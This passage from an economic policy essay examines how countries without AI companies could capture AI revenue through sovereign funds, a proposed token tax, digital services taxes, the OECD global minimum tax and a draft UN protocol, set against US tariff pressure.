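A public fund that paid out 5 percent of its value a year would need $30 billion, or 6 percent of the country's GDP, to provide the same $1.5 billion. The government would have to raise that money before it received anything from the fund. A poor country with heavy debts may be unable to do so, even though it may need the protection most.

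Shares have some advantages over a tax. The payments come from the companies rather than from local customers, and they can grow even if the country buys little AI. A country can also own shares without a treaty, and Norway's oil fund already invests abroad on a huge scale. But a fund that invests abroad depends on the laws of the countries where the companies are based.

A sharing law in one country can take wealth from people in another. If Senator Sanders's 50 percent share transfer became law, a foreign fund with $30 billion invested in the affected businesses would keep about $15 billion, while the yearly payments would go to Americans.

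### How a token tax would measure use

In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that AI companies pay a tax on what they bill for tokens to the country where people use the AI. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed a customer in Greece $1 would owe the Greek government 10 cents, wherever its data centre was. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above a revenue threshold.

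AI companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. The same sentence can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, and some models generate hidden reasoning tokens that customers never see. A company could also secretly use a cheaper model than the one it claims to use. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers, which run the data centres, check the reports in up to three stages:

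1. The cloud provider compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. The idea comes from Norway's oil taxes.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the output.

For example, a company might report that a million answers used 200 million tokens. If similar models average 800 tokens per answer, the standard amount would be 800 million. At $10 per million tokens, a 10 percent tax would rise from $200 to $800.

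Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. For now, auditors would need access to the inside of the model, which companies could resist to protect their intellectual property.

If a token tax is a percentage of the bill, a government might not need to count tokens. It could compare a company's reported sales with invoices and card payments. Token counts matter more if the tax is a fixed amount per token, and Irwin and colleagues are unclear about which they recommend. They argue that a token tax is more stable than a tax on computing, because a model that becomes twice as efficient still produces the same number of tokens. But if the company passes on the savings by halving its price, revenue from a percentage tax also halves, as it would under a tax on computing.

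Enforcement is harder for a country without data centres. The cloud provider is abroad and may belong to the same company as the AI model. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that owns both, but the government would enforce them mainly by threatening to shut the company out of its market. People can also download some models and run them on their own hardware, so there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, which would need the cooperation of the countries that control the chips.

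The United States and China could also use their economic power to stop smaller countries from adopting the tax. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition would be much harder to stop than a single country. They point out that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But those laws did not need the consent of every member country. EU tax laws generally do, so one reluctant government could block an EU-wide token tax.

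### What happened to digital services taxes

Several countries have already tried to tax American technology companies on their local sales. France has taxed revenue from services such as online marketplaces and advertising at 3 percent since 2019, according to Chiacu and Lawder in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax*. The tax applies to companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide.

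The United States argues that these taxes discriminate against its companies. In 2021, it announced 25 percent tariffs on goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey but immediately suspended them for 180 days to allow talks, according to One News Page's *U.S. Imposes Tariffs on Six Countries Over Digital Taxes*. In 2025, President Trump again threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes, and also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, according to Newswav's *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*. Restricting chips is a serious threat to any country that wants to run its own AI.

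Countries responded differently:

| Country | Digital services tax | Response to US pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Due to take effect in mid-2025 | Dropped it shortly beforehand |
| Britain | 2% | Considered a cut, but reached a trade deal without one |
| France | 3% | Kept it, and in 2025 lawmakers proposed 6% |

In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had already refused to scrap the French tax. The Next Web's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) reports that the EU said it would not back down either.

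A threat like this can easily outweigh the revenue. If the country in the earlier example sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States and a tariff halves that, its exporters lose $10 billion in sales, while the AI tax raises only $1.5 billion. The exporters might find other customers for some of the goods, but many governments would still give up the tax.

However, US law makes an immediate 100 percent tariff harder to impose than Trump's statement suggested. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains that the main replacement, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires an investigation, public comments and a hearing. In November 2026, the administration used Section 301 to propose a 15 percent tariff on the EU, the same rate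 as before the ruling, citing excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital taxes. But according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026), the administration also proposed new tariffs on Brazil, partly over a digital trade dispute.

A general consumption tax may be safer. If a government charges the same rate on foreign AI, local AI and everything else, the United States has less reason to call the tax discriminatory. But local customers probably bear most of the tax.

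### What the global minimum tax can reach

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a plan that included a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinational companies. The tax covers companies with more than €750 million in annual revenue and applies separately in each country where they operate. If a company pays 5 percent on $1 billion of profit in one country, it owes about $100 million more, before any deductions.

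Under the agreement, the country where the company reports the profit can collect this top-up first. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under a backup rule. That rule gave countries a reason to join, since another government could collect the tax if they didn't.

The United States objected that the backup rule let foreign governments tax American profits. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement by executive order in January 2025, and in May Congress considered extra taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the rule. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, the G7 group of rich countries agreed in June to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes.

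The final compromise came in January 2026. The negotiating group had 147 countries and jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025). Once countries write the exemption into their laws, American multinationals can choose to be exempt from the parent-country and backup rules. They still owe the top-up that a country charges on profits reported there. Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, is quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* as saying that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

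The minimum tax, the part that survived, is of limited use to a country that only buys AI. If an American AI company sells $15 billion of services there but reports all its profit in the United States, the country has no local profit on which to charge a top-up tax. The minimum tax helps mainly when a company has a profitable local subsidiary. It also limits what an AI company can save by moving profits to a tax haven, but the haven can collect the extra tax itself.

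### Treaties to share taxing rights

A separate OECD plan, Pillar One, was supposed to give countries more power to tax large companies where their customers are, but the talks stalled. In May 2026, the G7 expected a progress report by the end of the year, but Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) describes the goal as only a "shared understanding" of the challenges. In October, member countries asked the OECD to plan further work, according to Pinner's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (2026). The talks have not given any government a new right to tax AI profits.

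The United Nations is negotiating a protocol on cross-border services that could give countries without AI companies a claim. It published a draft in July 2026, alongside a broader tax convention. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) explains that the protocol would let countries tax payments to foreign suppliers of services, including automated digital services. At a rate of 10 percent, a business that owed a foreign AI company $1 million would send $100,000 to its own government and $900,000 to the company. Negotiators have not agreed on the rates.

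A subscription to an AI model seems likely to count as an automated digital service, though this depends on the final definition. An earlier draft of the UN protocol covered cloud computing and the supply of user data, according to The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants*. The protocol would have countries share the right to tax service payments, but it would not pool AI profits and divide them among countries.

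The draft has no legal force. ICTD's *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross-border services* describes it as a stand-alone treaty of 21 articles, but says it probably does not reflect every country's views. The final text is due in 2027, and the treaty would then bind only countries that joined. If the United States stayed out, its existing tax treaties would still limit what its treaty partners could collect from American companies.

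Negotiators are still arguing about the broader convention too. At a session in Nairobi under way in early December 2026, African countries proposed a commitment on each country's right to tax. Pakistan complained that the revised text gave countries no such right and asked for another protocol on the digital economy, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that the campaign group Tax Justice Network updates regularly.

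The Windfall Clause could send money across borders without a treaty, but no foreign government could make a company sign it.

### Whether to act before countries depend on foreign AI

A country can refuse to let an AI company sell to its residents, but this threat weakens as the country comes to rely on the company. Suppose foreign AI adds 1 percent to the example country's GDP today. If the company withdrew over a tax dispute, the country would lose $5 billion a year. Now suppose hospitals, banks and the government later depend on the same AI, so that its withdrawal would cut GDP by 30 percent, or $150 billion a year. The company would also lose more revenue by leaving, but it would have other customers.

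The digital tax dispute slightly supports acting early. Britain and France kept taxes they already collected, while Canada gave up one that had not taken effect. An existing tax may be easier to defend because a government that dropped it would have to replace the revenue. But Canada's heavy dependence on exports to the United States may explain its retreat better.

Agreement could become easier once the gains are large, because AI-producing countries could afford to be generous. If AI doubled the output of a $30 trillion economy, 1 percent of the new total would be $600 billion a year, or $150 for each of 4 billion people. The producing country would still be $29.4 trillion a year better off than before. Governments would also know which companies had made the money, and widespread job losses could bring more countries into a coalition.

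So far, larger profits have not been enough to produce an agreement. Pillar One stalled even though technology companies had become very profitable. The minimum tax won broad support after those companies had grown large, but the United States left within four years and then negotiated an exemption. Transformative AI could make bargaining harder if it let producing countries make most of what they now import. Countries with scarce minerals or good sites for data centres would still have something to offer, but many others would not.

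Irwin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which governments pass the token tax into law before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but phase it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. Agreeing on a threshold before anyone knows who will win makes sense for companies with similar chances of winning, but countries' chances differ. The United States and China already expect to have many of the winning companies, so they would see an early treaty mainly as a promise to pay. Other countries might have to offer something immediate in return, such as market access or an end to existing digital services taxes.
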